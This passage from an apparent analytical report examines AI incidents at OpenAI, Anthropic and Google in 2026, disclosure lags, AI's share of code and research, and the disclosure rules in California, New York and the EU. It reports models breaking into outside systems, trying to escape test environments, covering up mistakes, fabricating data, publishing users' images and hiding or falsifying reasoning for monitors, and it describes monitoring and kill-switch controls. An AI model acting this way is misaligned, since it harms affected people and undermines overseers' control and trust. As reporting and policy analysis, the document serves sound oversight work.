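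The attack also led Anthropic to review the records of its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test environments should have been closed off from the internet but were misconfigured. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the cases on 30 July, although the earliest dated from April. It might never have looked for them if Hugging Face had not detected OpenAI's agents.

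### How long the public waited

In two further cases in the table, others disclosed the incident before the company did. On 18 June, OpenAI agents got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this in September. Google confirmed a May incident only after a press report in September.

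"Knew by" means the latest date on which the company could have learned of the event, though it may have known much earlier. The lag is the time from the first day of the event to the first public account.

| Case | Event | Company knew by | Others told | Who spoke first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three breaches during tests | From April | 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
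| OpenAI, GitHub posting | 11 May or earlier | Soon afterwards | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 70 days |
| Google | May | September | September | The press | 93–152 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 98 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI, training run that reached the internet | 20 September | 20 September | About 25 September | OpenAI | About 5 days |

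The two short lags have different causes. Hugging Face noticed the attack and had no reason to wait for OpenAI. In the September case, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company was already under heavy scrutiny. In the other four cases, disclosure took at least ten weeks.

The delay between an incident and its disclosure includes both the time a company takes to discover the problem and the time it takes to report it. OpenAI reported its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. If Anthropic began its review after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, it found and published its three cases within two weeks. For most of the delay, Anthropic apparently didn't know about them.

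Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, 84 days after the break-in. That figure does not show how long OpenAI waited after finding out. The Australian government then knew for two weeks before Albanese told the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had been slower than it would have liked because it had to search petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of agents' activity records and work with the organisations affected. His explanation also implies that OpenAI had let agents act on the internet without being able to tell promptly where they had been.

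### How many incidents there were

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and began a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In these cases, models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. On 25 September, the company added that agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites in 53 instances. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but few are likely to have expected an agent to publish their images.

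That day OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not regard any of this as a breach. Press reports described some of the same activity as attempted hacking. What a company discloses depends as much on how it defines an incident as on how willing it is to be open.

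Mills (2026) reported a far higher count in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Her unnamed sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not public. These included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most were not known to have caused harm. In some of the tests, researchers had deliberately tried to make the models misbehave.

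A total like this means little without the number of runs. Mills's sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company carried out a million and 2% included something questionable, it would have 20,000 incidents even if none occurred in day-to-day use. Anthropic has published one such rate. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. This is some evidence of the model's persistence, but it does not predict how often the model would try to leave while helping an engineer with ordinary code.

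California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a third figure in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is one side's allegation, but it is a more useful count than "tens of thousands" because the state will have to identify the incidents and OpenAI can contest them. The case may also make public internal records that neither a leak nor a company announcement would have included.

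### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

OpenAI made three pauses public between July and September, and its announcements became more timely. It disclosed the withdrawal of the long-horizon model after the event. In August it described, in the past tense, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September OpenAI announced a pause that was still in force.

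On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. A person acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the company's later policy statement.

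OpenAI published that statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It has separate parts on research, internal deployment and external deployment. For research, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models in environments with no live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway. A system called Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

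Thirty-five seconds would be a great improvement on two and a half hours, but the count starts only when someone or something gives the instruction. In September, it took up to 18 minutes for a person to respond to the problem, and OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work. The share of drills in which Control Room stops a workload on time would be better evidence than its speed when it works, but only OpenAI or a reviewer with access can measure that share.

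IT之家 reports that when OpenAI deploys models internally, staff can give them access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. These details were not public when Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025. Isolation can't be the main safeguard at this stage, because a model needs access to code to fix it and to a data centre to investigate a fault there. OpenAI says it relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring during internal use.

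According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. This is broader than Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic published figures on how much of the checking humans do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. Such documentation would exist before a model reached staff, much earlier than a system card, but it would shorten the disclosure lag only if OpenAI published it.

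According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is an argument for announcing pauses early, because competitors can't match a precaution they haven't heard about, although some might take the announcement as a chance to get ahead.

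In September, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Wall Street Journal reported the decision before the company did. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A delayed release does not by itself show how a model is used internally. Staff may stop using it, or it may become another system that only the company can use.

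### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills made a stronger claim on this subject in November. Her sources said that the most advanced internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

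All of this comes from more than two dozen unnamed people. They may know the models well, but readers can't tell how many had worked with a particular model and how many were repeating colleagues' accounts. People who fear a technology are also more likely to talk to a reporter about its dangers. In narrower replies on the record, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a delay in pre-training. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, confirms that a model was beyond control.

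Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, a week before Mills's article. These were different from the unreleased systems her sources had described, so the releases do not disprove their account, but they do show that the debate inside the companies had not led to a general policy of keeping new models in-house.

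Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Others can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it, so this claim has better support than the claim that the same model is hard to control, for which no similar check exists.

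### Why incidents are a poor guide to internal deployment

These incidents are weak evidence of a much larger hidden deployment, since a company could have many of them in testing and training while hardly using its unreleased models for practical work. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches came from tests, and the incident of 20 September came from training. OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model's failures does give some evidence of wider use, since it revealed that staff had been using the model, but the model's GitHub posting also happened during an internal evaluation.

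A company without known incidents may still have extensive internal deployment. The public normally learns of an incident only if a model affects something outside the company and somebody notices and traces it back. Hugging Face noticed within days, while in the Medicare case OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the event. If a model damages only its developer's own code or data, there might be no outsider to notice.

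This makes incidents especially unhelpful for finding out where AI is used in data centres and chip design. If AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule placed jobs badly, Google's customers would probably never find out. A faulty kernel could slow a training run or spoil its results, and outsiders would be just as unlikely to notice. None of the incidents in the table exposed a scheduler, a kernel or a chip circuit.

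## Companies' own figures for AI's share of their work

Incidents rarely reveal routine internal use of AI, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures for how much of their code it writes or how much of their research it carries out. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things.

### AI's share of code

Google has at different times put AI's share of its new code at 25%, 50% and 75%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's parent company, Alphabet, for the 50% figure. The phrase "new code" does not show whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes, or how it treats a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then rewrites. The figures also exclude older code, which makes up much of what a company runs.

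Anthropic's figures seem to fall over time. In an early 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gave a figure of "more than 80%" for May 2026.

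According to a footnote in the same post, the leadership's estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% covers only lines that staff merged into the production codebase, the shared code behind the company's products and systems, so the lower figure does not reflect a fall in Claude's share. Anthropic's method for tracing lines to Claude also misses some of them, and the total includes lines that neither Claude nor a person wrote, such as the output of ordinary code generators. If those made up 5% of the total, Claude's share could not exceed 95%, even if Claude wrote all the rest.

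Anthropic says Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* says only that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Figures from outside the leading AI laboratories are lower, though most are also older. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions on GitHub from the United States. That study did not rely on a company's own count, but it measured the share of functions rather than lines of code.

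### One month's work counted three ways

Suppose a team merges 100 changes in a month. AI writes 20 of them, mostly long test files, at 400 lines each. People write the other 80, mostly short fixes to difficult code, at 25 lines each.

The team works 900 hours that month, including 50 spent instructing the AI and checking its code. Writing the AI's 20 changes by hand would have taken 150 hours, so the same output would have needed 1,000 hours without AI.

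| Count | AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| Changes merged | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Hours saved | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, so a company where AI saves a tenth of staff time could impress investors by reporting instead that AI writes 80% of its code.

The hours saved are the hardest to measure because nobody observes the same month without AI. They also depend on whether the team would have written those tests at all. If it would have skipped them, AI saved no time and added 50 hours of work, although the team did get some useful tests. Anthropic reports a similar real case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise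 have happened, so the four years do not count as time saved.

The amount of code an AI tool writes is also a poor measure of its value. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a few lines long, yet Google credits it with recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

### Four times the output, eight times the code

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Charnock and colleagues call this figure a mean, but it is a median, which is less sensitive to a few very high answers.

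Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic risk report, describes the same difficulty in getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

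Anthropic also counts the lines of code its engineers merge, a measure that does not rely on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. The opening of the post uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the eightfold rise instead of 2024. Output per engineer was already climbing in 2025, so the two comparisons should not give exactly the same multiple.

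Even if each employee's fourfold gain is real, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast, because some of the work does not speed up. Suppose a project used to take 40 weeks, with 24 spent on work that AI now does four times faster and 16 on training runs and human review that it does not speed up. The project now takes 6 + 16 = 22 weeks, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this limit, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck.

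### The work that Claude "leads"

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a person). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

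- At AL3, AI collaborates. It may do large parts of a task, but under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, makes this easy to miss by giving 90% as the share on which Claude "also collaborates".

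Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. That risk is considerable here because the line between "close direction" and "supervision" is a matter of judgement, and more than 64% of the work falls just below it. A slightly more generous rater could move much of that work into the "leads" category. The index would be more convincing if people had rated a sample of the same records and Anthropic published how often they agreed with the models.

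A share of work also depends on how jobs are weighted. If Claude leads many five-minute jobs while people lead a few that take months, counting jobs gives Claude a much larger share than counting time.

The same post includes operating figures that involve less judgement. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

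These figures also help show how much of the agents' work people check by hand, which Anthropic left unclear in April. The company now says its second system, which checks records after the event, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People examine about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

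### OpenAI's automated research intern

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system that completed one such task in ten could arguably meet it.

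OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, based on software that classifies their work and excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. But "automated" somewhat overstates how independently the agents work, especially as a task of a few days would probably need more help than one of a few hours.

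The post's best-known figure is that agents now do 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI calculates it by dividing the time agents spend running into eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time counts even when the work fails, so four agents that spent all day on the same bug without fixing it would add at least four workdays.

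OpenAI's researchers vary widely in how much they use agents. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI computing a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Both figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be lower. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

In July, Transformer reported that the proportion of OpenAI's computing power dedicated to writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold over six months. If the figure refers to a proportion, the starting share cannot have been more than 1%. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting or final share, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave coding a minor use of OpenAI's computers, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would make it half of all use. The increase is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the median researcher made only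 modest use of coding agents at the start of the year.

### Whether research itself has sped up

OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures for agents and code. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Very little of what the agents write is planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

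To test its models on this kind of judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic then tried 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models can often improve on a poor choice, but these results are much weaker evidence that they could direct the research.

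In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in the survey five months earlier. Amdahl's law could explain much of the gap, and optimistic answers some of it.

More recent estimates are higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that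 most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

That does not directly contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, because METR compared the present with the past, whereas Anthropic compared it with an imagined present without AI. Suppose progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, with AI accounting for 60% of the increase and more computing power and other changes accounting for the rest. Without AI, progress would run at 1.4 units a year, so AI has made it about 1.4 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4).

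It is no longer safe to conclude from the evidence that AI has not doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet this threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, as opposed to more computing power, must be a plausible cause.

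Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her view has some support, since METR's baseline runs until October 2025, eight months after Claude Code launched, and AI may already have raised it a little. But the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, is well short of a doubling.

### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

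Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric can track the automation of AI research, and propose fourteen to be used together. These are meant to show how much of the work AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the research. The researchers define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish something on many of the fourteen, though often only a partial match:

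| Metric | Closest published information |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Test results in system cards |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Anthropic's comparison of two researchers with a group of agents on one safety problem |
| 3. Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight catches | None in the September posts |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Results in system cards |
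| 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | None in the September posts |
| 6. Staff surveys on productivity | Anthropic's fourfold gain |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's statement that people set priorities; no survey |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's breakdown of what agents do, not of staff hours |
| 9. Share of AI output with defects, by level of review | Anthropic's study of bugs behind past incidents; no defect rate |
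| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Individual incidents, and Anthropic's count of blocked decisions |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | None in the September posts |
| 12. How computing power is divided | Anthropic's share for safety work |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | None in the September posts |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Scattered statements, such as Anthropic's on access controls |

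Companies can easily publish their models' scores on research tasks, and high scores are good publicity. Anthropic, for example, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that it does not represent a faster real training run.

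Chan and colleagues predicted some of this pattern. They rate task scores and staff surveys as low in sensitivity and expect companies to share good results for marketing and recruitment. They rate AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and defect rates as moderately to highly sensitive. Anthropic's figure for safety work is an exception, since it is not obviously flattering. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these conservative estimates and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers.

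The defect rate would be the most useful addition to the figures that companies already publish. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-written changes, analyses and records of training runs, then note who reviewed each one, what was wrong with it and when someone found the problem. Anthropic came close to this when it calculated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That figure measures how well the reviewer works, not how often Claude's own code is faulty. An 80% AI share of merged code would be much less encouraging if defects per AI-written change were rising.

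Companies could easily calculate staff numbers and the share of spending that goes on computing from existing records, but either figure can change for more than one reason. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a computing share of 90%. That share would rise if the company replaced people with agents, but also if chips became more expensive.

Even a full set of metrics would not determine how companies should respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that the companies reporting such figures have not proposed levels at which they would limit AI's role. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration concerns the speed of progress, so a company would not meet it by automating most of its research and losing track of how the work was done if its progress did not speed up.

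## What the law requires companies to disclose

No disclosure law required Google to announce its scheduling rule or Anthropic to publish its index of AI-led research. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that touch on internal use of AI, but they are meant to prevent severe harm. Most of what companies must report about internal use goes to officials in confidence.

### Who the state laws cover

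California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the earlier text, so descriptions of the Act from 2025 can be out of date. The state's statute book now contains the replacement, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

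Both state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

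Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that used its models only internally and sold nothing would not be a large developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or send the state reports on internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but New York's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

The two states' main duties compare as follows:

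| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it; it must cover internal use | Same |
| Transparency report | Developers publish it when they make a new model available to third parties | Same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
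| Critical safety incident | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Report to a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| State's own yearly report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

### What companies must publish

Nearly all these duties concern "catastrophic risk". New York's text, which is close to California's, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

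- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. Among other things, the developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

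A framework describes procedures but does not have to name the models that staff are using or the systems those models can reach. A company could therefore comply fully and still keep a new internal model secret.

A developer must publish a transparency report for a particular model only when it "deploys" that model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Under SB 53, Anthropic therefore didn't have to publish a report when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It probably did have to on 7 April, when outside partners gained access to the model to look for security flaws. This legal duty explains the date of the system card better than Anthropic's own policy, which depends on whether the model had been "released".

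However, the law requires very little of what the card contains. A transparency report must include a few basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. None of these requirements covers what staff did with the model before its release.

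Companies may remove passages from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The exception for trade secrets is broad enough to cover many details of data centres and chips.

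Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These prohibitions do not cover efficiency claims, so officials could not use either law to challenge Google's figure of 0.7% or OpenAI's claim of "massive area reductions".

### What goes only to officials

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. Developers in California submit these summaries through a secure portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which describes the portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers and members of the public can use the same portal to report critical safety incidents.

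The official summaries of earlier versions of the California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), do not mention internal-use reports, so lawmakers apparently added that requirement late. Companies must send only summaries of their assessments, not test results or records of what a model did. Because the requirement applies to "any" assessment, it is also unclear what a company must send if it has done none since its last summary.

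The summaries are quarterly by default in both states, though Kwon and Casper describe them simply as quarterly. A developer in California can set another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing. In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, has to agree to the change.

Under DIGIT's current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of a quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If that rule had applied to Mythos Preview, a summary would have been due by 30 April 2026, 65 days after staff began using the model. By then the public had known about the model for over a month, and its system card had been public for more than three weeks. The summaries would be more useful to regulators for models that a company does not intend to announce.

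Members of the public cannot obtain the summaries through freedom-of-information requests. California exempts them from its public records law (section 22757.13, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack). New York has a similar exemption, but it refers to assessments under section 1421 of the Act, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error. The mismatch probably makes little practical difference, because the Act separately requires DIGIT to set up a confidential channel and restrict access to the reports.

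In New York, DIGIT may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other public bodies. The corresponding clause in California mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries.

### Which incidents count

California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the theft or alteration of them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
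- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Few of the incidents that became public in 2026 clearly fit the law's criteria. Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of the Hugging Face attack or the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, and neither came close to the threshold for a catastrophe. Mythos Preview's attempts to cover up violations during internal use come closest to fitting the remaining criterion, deception, but the developer would first have to decide that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

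Under this part of SB 53, an incident is reportable as a "loss of control" of a model only if someone is hurt. California's attorney general used the phrase much more broadly when he accused OpenAI of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour limit starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers have that evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the investigation is still going on. The company can correct the report later. Under DIGIT's guidance, a 24-hour warning to the police or another authority does not replace the report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

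Neither deadline would have sped up the disclosure of Anthropic's three breaches by much, because both periods begin only when a company notices an incident.

Both states require incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use. This could eventually provide a count of such incidents, but the public will see only anonymised totals. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must report yearly to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The law sets no exact date for the first yearly report and doesn't require the office to include anything from the internal-use summaries. Because the law defines incidents so narrowly, the yearly report could list very few for 2026, although companies and journalists described dozens of episodes of misconduct by AI models that year.

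New York's yearly report starts a year later and can cover more. DIGIT may include recommended changes to the Act and any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the report could describe patterns in internal use without identifying a company.

Federal reporting rules could mean that California receives fewer incident reports. California and New York can both let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal standard, even if that standard sends nothing to the state. New York would require developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it, but California's text has no such condition.

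### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal use

The AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering it, and concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use, though the question is open.

The argument that the Act covers internal AI systems is fairly direct. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use". A company that gave its engineers in Dublin or Paris an internal coding agent would seem to meet that definition. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, so an American developer could fall under it by running an AI research system in the United States and sending the results to staff in the EU.

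The Act is harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as Gemini and Claude, because it covers them only when a company places them "on the market". Pistillo finds the best basis for covering internal use in recital 97, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost all serious internal use involves doing this, because a model needs tools, data and permissions to do useful work.

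"Placing on the market" could also be read to include use in the developer's own business. European Commission guidelines support this reading by giving use "for internal processes" as an example. But this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system only if its developer "specifically" built it, and uses it, for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company could claim this exemption for its internal models, but the wording makes it hard to apply to a general model that also writes production code. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is not exempt once the system is in service.

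The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model built to study how AI systems deceive people would be exempt, but work on making better use of graphics processors would not.

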